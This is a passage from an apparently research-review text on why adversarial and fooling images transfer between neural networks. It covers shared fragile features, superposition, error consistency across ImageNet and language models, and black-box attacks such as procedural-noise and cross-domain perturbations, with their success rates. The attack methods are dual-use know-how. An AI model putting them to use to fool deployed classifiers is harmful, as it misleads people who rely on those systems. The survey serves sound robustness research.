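To connect these patterns with transfer, the team trained five other network designs on the set with shifted labels. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled normally trained versions of the designs that learned most from this set. The same relation held for label transfer, which counts only cases where the target model chose the intended wrong class. Five designs are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that networks share mistakes when they pick up the same fragile patterns.

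Visible patterns seem to transfer as well. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that small perturbations made on a robust network fool ordinary networks more effectively than those made on an ordinary network. One would expect the opposite if networks shared only fragile, invisible patterns. The paper describes the fragile patterns as small pieces entangled with larger patterns that people can recognise. In the class inversion results, too, images with more of the structure of real photographs transferred better.

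The patterns that networks share apparently depend on their training objective as well as their training images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared classifiers trained on labels with networks trained on other tasks, such as matching altered copies of a picture or filling in hidden parts. Fragile patterns that were useful under one method were of little use under the others, and adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

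### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

The experiments with relabelled images kept every picture looking nearly normal. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, instead removed almost all of each picture. They masked one pixel at a time, choosing the one whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. For CIFAR-10, they left the last 5% of pixels unchanged, or about 51 of 1,024.

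A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with about 95.2% of full images, and was on average slightly more confident about the remnants. Four people who saw remnants of 100 images named the right class 19.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network confidently assigns a class based on pixels in which a person would see no evidence for it.

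On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels lay near the edges. For a pizza, they came mostly from the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were pieces of sky. Any network trained on the same photographs could learn the same associations, such as bamboo with pandas.

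But the CIFAR-10 remnants transferred poorly. When Carter and colleagues gave the ResNet18's remnants to other networks trained on full images, another ResNet18 classified 25.8% correctly, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Guessing would get about 10%, and networks trained on full images did no better than that on randomly chosen pixels. The networks therefore had something in common, but most of the remnants worked only on the network that selected them.

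Even so, a new network could learn from the remnants. A ResNet18 trained only on the remnants of the training images classified 95.0% of the test remnants correctly, while one trained on random pixels reached 51.3%. In all six pairings tested, remnants selected with one network design also worked for training another. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of CIFAR-10, and that there are many such patterns a network could use.

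If they are right, the accidents a and b may not be just noise. Each network may rely on its own subset of the many patterns that predict the class, and mistakes would transfer between networks where these subsets overlap.

However, the training result may overstate how much information the pixels hold. The original network's predicted class determined which pixels were kept, in both training and test images, so a new network could learn to infer the class from the pixels' positions. The 25.8% result does not have this problem, because the other networks were not trained on remnants.

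### Mistakes that belong to one network

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that small perturbations need not exploit shared patterns. The method alters an image to push one ResNet18 towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten others on the right one. In the two-classifier example, this amounts to removing s from the input and leaving only a.

Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used in the search. The table compares this method with a standard gradient search, under limits on either the change to each pixel or the total change. The last two columns come from repeating Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with labels shifted by one class.

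| Search and limit | Fools the source model | Same wrong class on a new network | Correct label after training on the altered images | Shifted label after training on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, total change | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total change | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

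Both searches fool the source model almost every time, but only the standard one finds images that transfer. A network trained on Nakkiran's images also learns nothing useful from the invisible perturbations and instead learns to match the visible animals with the shifted labels. The perturbations that transfer therefore seem to be the ones a new network can learn something useful from.

The table also qualifies the original experiment by showing that the invisible patterns outweigh the visible ones only under some conditions. When the change to each pixel was limited, even the standard search produced a network that gave shifted labels more often than correct ones.

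Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples rely on useful patterns, or that the dataset alone causes them. Some patterns might be learnable only by certain network designs. They added Nakkiran's images to their comparison of learning and transfer, and the new point fell close to the existing trend.

Overfitting can cause mistakes that have no useful pattern behind them. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training images mislabeled. A simple linear rule for this task would withstand a change of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a change of 0.01 was enough to flip the trained network's answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile only as it fit the wrong labels.

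### More features than dimensions

A further explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. At each layer, a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and many researchers think that it represents each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. The number of perpendicular directions cannot exceed the number of dimensions. An ImageNet ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so the directions for at least some classes must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it means that activating one feature also slightly activates others. The reading for a feature is

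reading = its own activation + sum of (activation of each other feature × overlap with that feature)

Suppose the "frog" direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. An ordinary photograph might activate five of them at a strength of 0.2 each, which adds a harmless 0.1 to the reading for "frog". An image that activates all 100 at the same strength adds 2, which could be enough to make the network classify it as a frog when it contains none. Superposition works because real images activate few features at a time, but someone searching for a mistake can construct an image that activates many.

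This explains transfer only if different networks arrange their features in the same way. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training data can cause this. They used an artificial task in which each input value counts as evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. In the version they illustrate, the network has to pass seven classes through a layer of only two numbers, so the class directions share a plane. Networks tend to arrange classes that often occur together so that they interfere as little as possible. They varied how often classes occurred together and trained several networks on each kind of data, changing only the random start.

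| Correlations in the training data | Arrangement of the classes in different networks | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | varies freely | 5% |
| Pairs of classes occur together | partly fixed | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring occur together | nearly the same, apart from rotation | 98% |

Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks whose feature arrangements differ only by a rotation have exactly the same best perturbations, because rotation leaves every overlap between features unchanged. They also found that when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They count an attack as successful whenever it changes the answer to any wrong class, so the table measures error transfer, not whether two networks choose the *same* wrong class.

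The transfer rates come from the artificial task, and the evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, using five random starts for each width. The overlaps between class directions were correlated across networks, at 0.99 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.80 when it had ten. "Cat" usually ended up nearer to "dog" than to less similar classes, as expected if the data shape the arrangement.

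The overlaps also helped predict how a perturbation would affect classes it did not target. For example, changing a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 in networks with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 in those with a ten-dimensional layer. The two-dimensional networks classified just 58.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones, so the account worked best for networks too inaccurate for most uses. A strong penalty on large weights produced a similar effect without a narrow layer, because it led the network to use fewer dimensions.

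Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. When each feature appeared less often, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks made them store fewer features. So in these networks, superposition and vulnerability to attack could each influence the other.

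No one can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so on ImageNet ResNet18s Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training for robustness changes superposition, not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time, and used the reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. The error was lower for networks trained to resist attacks, suggesting that they had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, as expected if an attack adds up many small overlaps between features. These experiments measure how vulnerable networks are, not how often mistakes transfer between them, and Gorton and Lewis accept that other causes may contribute to the vulnerability.

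The superposition account is compatible with the existence of useful but fragile patterns. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation mixes useful features that happen to interfere with the target, which would explain why a new network can learn from mislabelled images. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

### From small perturbations to unfamiliar images

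Except for the experiments with masked pixels, the evidence so far comes from small changes to ordinary inputs. It applies to fooling images and other out-of-distribution inputs only if the patterns that make networks misclassify a photograph also determine which class they choose for an image that has no correct class.

Adding a given pattern to an image changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount whether the image is a digit, a photograph or plain grey. Goodfellow and colleagues tested how far this holds for a deep network by adding more and more of one pattern to a handwritten 4. The ten class scores changed almost linearly with the amount added, and the network gave the same wrong answer over a wide range. The scores became extreme as the readable 4 turned into a meaningless image. The small perturbation and the meaningless image thus exploited the same direction, though this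 demonstration used only one digit and one network.

An ordinary gradient search may find fewer shared patterns when it starts far from real images. Nakkiran's standard search gave the same wrong class on a new network for 52.1% of slightly altered CIFAR-10 images. In the 2023 tests on ImageNet, plain gradient ascent from Gaussian noise rarely did so. The comparison is loose because the datasets, network designs and numbers of classes all differ, but it is a reason not to assume that transfer rates for small perturbations also hold for noise.

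In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on MNIST digits and ran it on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Every answer was necessarily wrong, with a dress labelled "8", for example. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then correctly classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits. The original network's answers must therefore have depended on patterns that also distinguish digits, because the new network could not have learned to classify digits from arbitrary labels.

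Wallace sees this as a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, even when all of them are wrong. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and add that the second network picks up useful features from the first, as in their own experiment. They also note that another team could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise alone, so pictures of clothing may reveal more about what a network has learned than noise does.

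The new network in Wallace's experiment learned from the original network's answers, so the two were not trained independently. Wallace did not report whether two networks trained separately on handwritten digits would call the same dress an "8".

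## Is shared training data what makes the mistakes shared?

Shared training data makes shared mistakes more likely but does not guarantee them, and models can share mistakes without it. Researchers have made images on which networks trained on the same dataset confidently disagree, while networks trained on separate halves of a dataset still make many of the same mistakes. Where the images come from and how people labelled them seem to matter more than the particular examples a network saw. But most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary photographs, and networks may all fail on a photograph because it is hard.

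### Images made to divide two networks

A transfer test looks for an image that fools two networks in the same way. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for the opposite, an image that two models confidently assign to different classes. To make model A answer "7" and model B answer "3", they scored each image by the smallest of four numbers:

- the probability that model A gives to 7
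- one minus the probability that model A gives to 3
- the probability that model B gives to 3
- one minus the probability that model B gives to 7

If model A gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and 3 a probability of 0.02, while model B gives 3 a probability of 0.90 and 7 a probability of 0.05, the score is 0.90. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. An image counts as controversial if its score is 0.75 or higher. Each model has a separate yes-or-no output for every class, so it can also reject all ten classes.

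The team compared nine MNIST models and seven CIFAR-10 models. For each pair of models, they tried to make 90 images, one for every combination of two different classes. Some of the MNIST searches failed. Most of the CIFAR-10 searches succeeded on the first attempt.

When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images were usually unrecognizable to people. This was true even of two very similar MNIST models. One was a single network with a test error of 0.47%. The other combined ten networks of the same design, each trained to detect one digit, and had a test error of 0.64%. Both models were trained on the same handwritten digits and agreed on nearly all ordinary digits, but the search still found meaningless images that the two confidently classified as different digits.

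The pair of linear classifiers from the previous section shows how this can happen. Model A has the weights s + a and model B has the weights s + b, where s comes from the shared data and a and b are accidents of training. An input along s + a made both models answer "frog". Now take an input of length t that points along a − b instead. The shared part s contributes nothing to either score:

score of model A = t × r / √2

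score of model B = −t × r / √2

With r = 1 and t = 3, as before, model A is 89.3% confident in "frog" and model B is 89.3% confident in "truck". So the same two models can share confident mistakes in one direction and confidently contradict each other in another.

The training method made a difference in Golan and colleagues' experiment. One MNIST model was generative, meaning that it learned what each digit looks like instead of only how to tell the digits apart. When the team paired it with an ordinary classifier, the search almost always produced a readable digit, the one assigned to the generative model. For example, an image had to look something like a 7 for the generative model to classify it as a 7, while the ordinary classifier confidently classified the same image as a 3. Both models had learned from the same images, but only the ordinary classifier was easy to fool with a meaningless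 pattern.

These results show that such disagreements exist, but they can't show how common they are because the search looked only for disagreements. Golan and colleagues also used a single trained copy of each model, so they could not separate the effect of a model's design from that of its random initialization. Two of the models were also trained on extra data. One MNIST network was trained on images that were not digits as well as on MNIST, and one CIFAR-10 network was first trained on ImageNet.

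### Images that match a network's internal state

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images that a network processes in almost the same way as a given photograph. They called them model metamers, after the term for different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. The method has three steps:

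1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activity at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and change the pixels until they produce nearly the same activity at that stage.
3. Keep the image only if the match is far closer than for two random photographs and the network gives it the photograph's class.

Later stages depend only on earlier ones, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage. The network that produced a metamer of a dog photograph therefore classifies it as "dog", whatever it looks like to a person.

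The researchers made metamers for five networks trained on ImageNet and asked 22 people to sort them into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early stages, but their accuracy on those from the last stages was close to chance (about 6%). Many of the last-stage metamers looked like noise. Another five networks, trained on larger datasets, gave a similar result.

Metamers that people could not recognise also tended to be unrecognisable to other models. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that people and other networks do respond to. A network's training data and task would not explain this insensitivity if other networks with the same data and task lack it.

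Metamers seem to transfer less well than the CPPN fooling images, about a fifth of which kept their class between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. One likely reason is that a metamer has to match a whole pattern of internal activity, including the parts peculiar to one network, while a fooling image only has to raise one class score. The search method may also contribute, since plain gradient searches that started from noise rarely produced transferable fooling images either.

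### When the data alone predict a shared mistake

For some simple classifiers, the data guarantee a shared weakness. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* proves this for a small perturbation that can be calculated without any model. In a set of handwritten 3s and 7s, for example, the perturbation added to an image of a 3 is a small fraction of the difference between the average 7 and the average 3.

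The proof covers any classifier that turns an input into a list of features and then takes a weighted sum of them. That includes most neural networks, whose last layer does the weighted sum. It requires two conditions:

- *Alignment.* The final weights point partly along the line between the two classes' average features. The cosine of the angle between them, Δ, has to be well above the classifier's error rate.
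- *Preserved direction.* Shifting the input towards the other class's average also shifts its features towards that class's average features, without too much sideways movement.

The second condition can be written as

average forward movement ≥ 1 + [(1 − Δ) / Δ] × average sideways movement

where both movements are measured in units of half the distance between the two classes' average features. If Δ is 0.5, the forward movement has to exceed the sideways movement by at least one unit. When both conditions hold, the perturbation is certain to fool the classifier on some inputs, though the theorem does not say on how many.

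The researchers tested the same perturbation on four kinds of classifier trained to separate 3s from 7s.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Direction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

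The shifted digits remained easy to read, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit. No model guided the perturbation, so its success against all four classifiers must come from the data and what the classifiers learned from them, not from quirks of a source model. The convolutional network was the most resistant, and it is also the one for which the guarantee does not hold.

The researchers also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fooled both of two MNIST networks. For an average digit, 44 fooled one fully connected network, and 25 of those also fooled another. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 transferred. The training data were the same in both comparisons, so the amount of overlap must also depend on the kind of network.

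### A cue that only one classifier can use

The same paper describes a task on which transfer fails completely. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of small perturbations transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in images of a 3 and the same sign in images of a 7.

The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels, so it learns this cue. A linear classifier can only add up contributions from each pixel, so it cannot use the cue and still relies on the digit's shape. Both classifiers remain easy to fool. Changing the sign of the two central pixels fools only the quadratic classifier, and a faint smudge over the digit fools only the linear one. Fooling both at once requires both changes.

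This counterexample shows that two vulnerable models trained on identical data can share none of the tested mistakes. It depends on a cue that one of the models cannot represent, and the paper does not establish whether any real dataset contains such a cue. But even networks with the same design can fail to share mistakes after training on identical data, as in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task with uncorrelated features.

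### Networks trained on separate halves of a dataset

Networks can share mistakes even when they are trained on different examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports an early test in which a "relatively large fraction" of small-perturbation adversarial examples also fooled networks trained from scratch on a set that had no images in common with the original network's. Memorising the same examples therefore cannot fully explain the shared mistakes.

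This result follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that networks all resemble one linear classifier, because different parts of a dataset should lead to nearly the same weights. For example, half of MNIST has about 3,000 images of each digit. If the brightness of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.3 among images of a 7, its average over 3,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 / √3,000, or about 0.005. The average 7 is therefore almost the same in both halves, and so is any perturbation based on it.

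In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. They trained versions of ResNet-18, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the random start, the order of the images, the optimiser or the learning rate. They also trained a network of a different design, and two networks on separate halves of the ImageNet training set. Error consistency (κ), which measures overlap in errors, corrected for accuracy, was around 0.7 whatever they changed.

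The networks classified about 69% of the validation photographs correctly. Two such networks with unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on 57% of photographs. A κ of 0.7 means the actual figure was about 87%. Networks with no training images in common agreed about as much as networks that differed only in their random start.

Networks can therefore make the same mistakes without training on the same examples. But the two halves came from the same websites, and the same process labeled them, so if wood often appears with nails in one half, it does in the other half too. Finding out whether shared mistakes require data from the same *source* means comparing datasets that different people collected in different ways.

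### Which changes make errors less alike

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 models, including several trained on datasets other than ImageNet. They paired each model with the same ResNet-50 and counted the ImageNet test photographs that exactly one of the two got right. They limited the main comparison to models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results.

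If two such models made unrelated errors, exactly one of them would be right on about 36% of photographs. The last column below gives error consistency, calculated from the count and each model's accuracy.

| Model paired with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Exactly one is right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | random start | 8.5% | 0.77 |
| MobileNet-V2 | design | 10.3% | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | design (vision transformer) | 14.7% | 0.60 |
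| SimCLR | first learns from ImageNet pictures without labels | 12.8% | 0.65 |
| ViT-S/16 | design, and a larger version of ImageNet | 12.5% | 0.65 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | design, training method and dataset | 21.4% | 0.41 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | design, training method and dataset | 23.0% | 0.37 |

ALIGN, like CLIP, learns from a large collection of pictures paired with text. "Zero-shot" means the model chooses among ImageNet's class names without training on ImageNet's labels.

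The errors of CLIP and ALIGN are clearly the least similar to those of ResNet-50, though they still overlap more than expected by chance. But these models differ from ResNet-50 in almost every way, so the table alone does not show that the dataset is responsible. Changing only the design or the training method had a smaller effect. The transformer trained on the larger version of ImageNet made errors at least as similar to ResNet-50's as the one trained on ImageNet itself, perhaps because both datasets were collected in the same way.

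Some of the models outside the main comparison help to separate these factors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues list four pretrained models in two versions, one used without training on ImageNet's labels and one with some final training on them. Calculating error consistency with ResNet-50 for both versions gives:

| Pretrained model | κ without final training on ImageNet | κ with final training on ImageNet |
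|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| CLIP-L | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| CLIP-S (a smaller CLIP) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| BiT | 0.34 | 0.51 |

BiT is an especially useful comparison because it learned from labelled photographs, as ResNet-50 did, but from a different dataset, JFT. When BiT wasn't trained on ImageNet, its errors differed from ResNet-50's as much as ALIGN's did. Models trained on different datasets can therefore make different errors even when their training objectives are much the same. Some of the difference may be an artifact of matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's and of this version's accuracy of only 66%.

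All four models became more like ResNet-50 after training on ImageNet. For ALIGN and the two CLIP models, that training changed only a final linear layer. The comparison doesn't show whether the models learned some of the same misleading associations or just ImageNet's labelling habits, such as which of two overlapping class names its labellers preferred.

Differences in the kinds of photograph each model handled well also suggest that training data matter. CLIP-S did better than ResNet-50 on man-made things and worse on nature. It differed from SimCLR in a similar way, although both learn by matching pairs (pictures with captions for CLIP, altered copies of the same picture for SimCLR). Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data are a large part of the reason.

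### Photographs that every network gets wrong

Two models can also fail on the same photograph because the photograph or its label is faulty. If someone labels a picture of a wolf "fox", every good classifier will appear to make the same mistake. Many models will also fail together on a picture that shows a desk, a lamp and a notebook but has only one accepted label.

Meding and colleagues found that such shared difficulty is very common. They compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, SimCLR and CLIP. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of the ImageNet validation photographs, which the team called trivial. At most one model was right on another 11.5%, which the team called impossible. Only the remaining 42.5% could show much about how models differ.

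Wrong labels explained only a small part of this pattern. People shown one trivial and one impossible photograph picked the one that was easier for networks 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Impossible photographs more often contained several kinds of object, lacked a clear main subject or showed something in an unusual way.

When the team removed the trivial and impossible photographs, agreement between models fell sharply, in many cases to a κ close to zero. They conclude that the mix of easy and hard images hides real differences between models. But this selection exaggerates the drop, because it removes photographs on which the models agree. With only two models, removing every photograph that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements. With 11 models, the bias is smaller but still present.

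Shared difficulty can arise even without real photographs. Meding and colleagues also made a dataset of pure noise with 100 classes that differed only in how strongly the pixels varied. Classes 1 and 2 are easy to tell apart because the variation doubles, while classes 98 and 99 are nearly identical. Networks trained on this dataset also made highly consistent errors. The overlap between classes was enough to cause them, since the dataset contained no objects or backgrounds from which to learn a misleading association.

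Agreement on a fooling image is harder to explain this way. A blurry wolf may look like a fox to anyone, but a pattern of stripes has no correct class, and people see no particular object in it. If two networks both label it "starfish", the most likely reason is something both learned. Unfamiliar photographs fall in between, since some resemble one of the available classes. Meding and colleagues cite earlier results on three sets of out-of-distribution images, where κ between convolutional networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. The overlap is large, but some of those images may have been hard for every network.

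### Language models with overlapping training data

Large language models probably learn from much of the same text, though developers rarely publish the details. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 349 models tested on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models tested on 14,042 questions from HELM. The researchers compared pairs of models only on the questions both got wrong, so that accurate models wouldn't look alike just because they are usually right.

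Average agreement was 60% on HELM. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks among the wrong options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picks would.

The researchers then used regression to estimate which traits go with higher agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two HELM models from different developers would agree on about 60% of their shared errors if both had average accuracy, and on about 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate.

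The regression doesn't include a measure of how much two models' training data overlap. Two models from the same developer may share data, but they may also share a training method, or one may be a modified copy of the other. Accurate models may agree because they were trained on more of the same text, but there are other possible explanations.

Errors in the answer key could also make agreement on "wrong" answers rise with accuracy, even if the models had no blind spots in common. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions and both models give the real answer to all of those, these questions make up 3 of every 40 apparent errors for models with 60% accuracy, and 3 of every 10 for models with 90% accuracy. Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect, because the questions that good models still miss may be mostly the ones with such options.

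The paper includes a test without answer options, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found that the differences were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. But if a human rating is too low, every model will seem to have rated that résumé too high, so part of the correlation may come from errors in the human ratings.

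*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also corrects for accuracy, using a measure called CAPA. CAPA uses the formula for error consistency, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probabilities that the models give to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if each model always gave the right option its average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With four options and an average of 0.7 on the right one for both models, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.70 would then give a CAPA of (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.375.

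The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had more similar errors. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. They also found signs that using an alternative architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

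CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Two identical models that always give 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the other three have an observed agreement of exactly 0.52, so their CAPA is zero. If more accurate models also give more extreme probabilities, their CAPA could rise for that reason alone. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers saw consistent trends with other measures of similarity.

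Both studies give good evidence that language models' errors overlap, even when the models come from different developers. They are weaker evidence about whether shared training data causes the overlap than tests on fooling images would be, because an ordinary question can itself lead models to the same wrong answer.

### What can be attributed to data, task and training method

The particular examples in a training set appear to matter least. Networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet agreed with each other about as much as networks trained on all of it, and small perturbations transferred between networks that shared no training examples. This may not hold for small datasets, where two halves can differ considerably by chance.

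The source of the examples and the way people labelled them probably matter more. Without fine-tuning on ImageNet, ALIGN, BiT and the two CLIP models were much less similar to ResNet-50 than networks trained only on ImageNet were, and fine-tuning made all four more similar to it. But their errors still overlapped with ResNet-50's more than expected by chance. Difficult photographs, or similar content in datasets collected by different people, could account for much of the remaining overlap. The same explanations could also apply to YOLOv3, which learned from a different dataset but failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3.

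The training method and the type of model affect which patterns in the data a model uses. The quadratic classifier used a cue that the linear one could not represent, and the generative model resisted meaningless images that fooled ordinary classifiers trained on the same digits. Two models are therefore most likely to share a mistake when their data contain the same misleading pattern and both learned to use it.

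None of these studies varied only the training data and measured how the transfer of fooling images changed. A direct test would train networks of one design on the same images, on separate halves of one dataset, and on two datasets with the same classes that different teams collected independently. Researchers could then make fooling images on one network and measure label transfer and confidence transfer to the others, with unselected images as a base rate. A drop in transfer from the first condition to the second would show the effect of sharing particular examples, and a further drop in the third would show the effect of sharing a source.

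## How much must someone know about the training data to find such inputs?

Someone can often make a classifier err without knowing anything about its training data. Seeing the classifier's answers often lets them make it confidently give a wrong answer of their choosing. Making a second network repeat a chosen mistake is much harder, even with the whole training set. Most of the evidence below concerns small perturbations of ordinary photographs and measures only whether errors transfer, so it is weak evidence of how confident the second network would be.

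### Knowledge of the data and knowledge of the model

A network's weights and answers both depend on its training images, so access to either can make up for not having the images. The table lists the kinds of access a searcher might have.

| What the searcher has | Images from the same task | Answers from the target model | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to the target | none | none | none |
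| Unrelated images | none | none | one trained for another task |
| The target's output scores | none | thousands | none needed |
| A few examples | 20 or fewer | none | a small one trained on those examples |
| A substitute model | a small starting set | many | one trained on the target's answers |
| The target's training dataset | all of them | none | one or more trained on the same images |
| The target's weights | none needed | unlimited | the target itself |

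The rows are ordered only roughly from least to most knowledge. Someone with no images but 50,000 answers from the target model may be better off than someone with 20 images and no answers.

### Generic textures

Procedural noise is a family of formulas for generating natural-looking textures in computer graphics, including those in films. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) added such textures to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They made 1,000 patterns with each of two formulas, Perlin noise and Gabor noise. No pattern changed a pixel by more than 16 of the 256 brightness levels.

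The team made the patterns without training images, a source model or answers from the target. They used some general knowledge of neural networks, because they chose formulas that produce patterns resembling perturbations other researchers had calculated from networks' weights.

Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered photographs. Random noise that shifted every pixel by the full 16 levels raised this to a median of 27.0%. The median was 49.1% for Gabor patterns and 57.7% for Perlin patterns, so a typical Perlin pattern raised the error rate far more than random noise that was at least as strong.

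The same pattern often worked on several networks. The table shows one Perlin pattern tested on four of them.

| Network | Errors on unaltered photographs | Errors with the pattern added |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |

This pattern is not typical, since its 73.2% error rate was the highest of any Perlin pattern on Inception v3. But patterns that caused many errors on one network generally caused many on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80. Co and colleagues think the most likely reasons are the networks' shared training set, learning algorithms and components such as convolutional layers. Their comparison cannot separate these causes, because all the classifiers learned from ImageNet. The patterns also made the object detector YOLOv3 less accurate, although it was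 trained on different photographs.

These results show error transfer, but label transfer was probably much lower, because most patterns did not push photographs towards any one class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label applied to at most 10% of the photographs. Exceptions included a Gabor pattern that made Inception v3 give the label "window screen" to 37.8% of the photographs it fooled. The mistakes can also have low confidence. In the team's example, adding the pattern to a photograph of a cat changed a network's answer from "tabby", with a confidence of 0.71, to "shower curtain", with a confidence of 0.24.

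The attack in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses no training data, queries or source model. It fooled ten ImageNet networks 98.13% of the time on average, which the paper describes as competitive with methods that use a source model.

Rates like this depend heavily on how much the method may change each pixel. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) added plain Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs. VGG-19 changed its answer for 24% of them when each pixel could change by at most 10 brightness levels, and for 61% when the limit was 32.

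### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

The noise was a control for an experiment on whether images from one field can help fool networks trained on another. Naseer and colleagues used a generator, a network that adds a perturbation to an image. They trained it on paintings, comics or chest X-rays to widen the gap between a source classifier's scores for the original and altered images. Then they ran it on ImageNet photographs and counted how often the perturbations changed other networks' answers.

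In the version that used the least knowledge, the source classifier was ChexNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table gives the share of photographs for which each target model changed its answer.

| Images used to train the generator | VGG-19, limit 10 | ResNet-50, limit 10 | DenseNet-121, limit 10 | VGG-19, limit 32 | ResNet-50, limit 32 | DenseNet-121, limit 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
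| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
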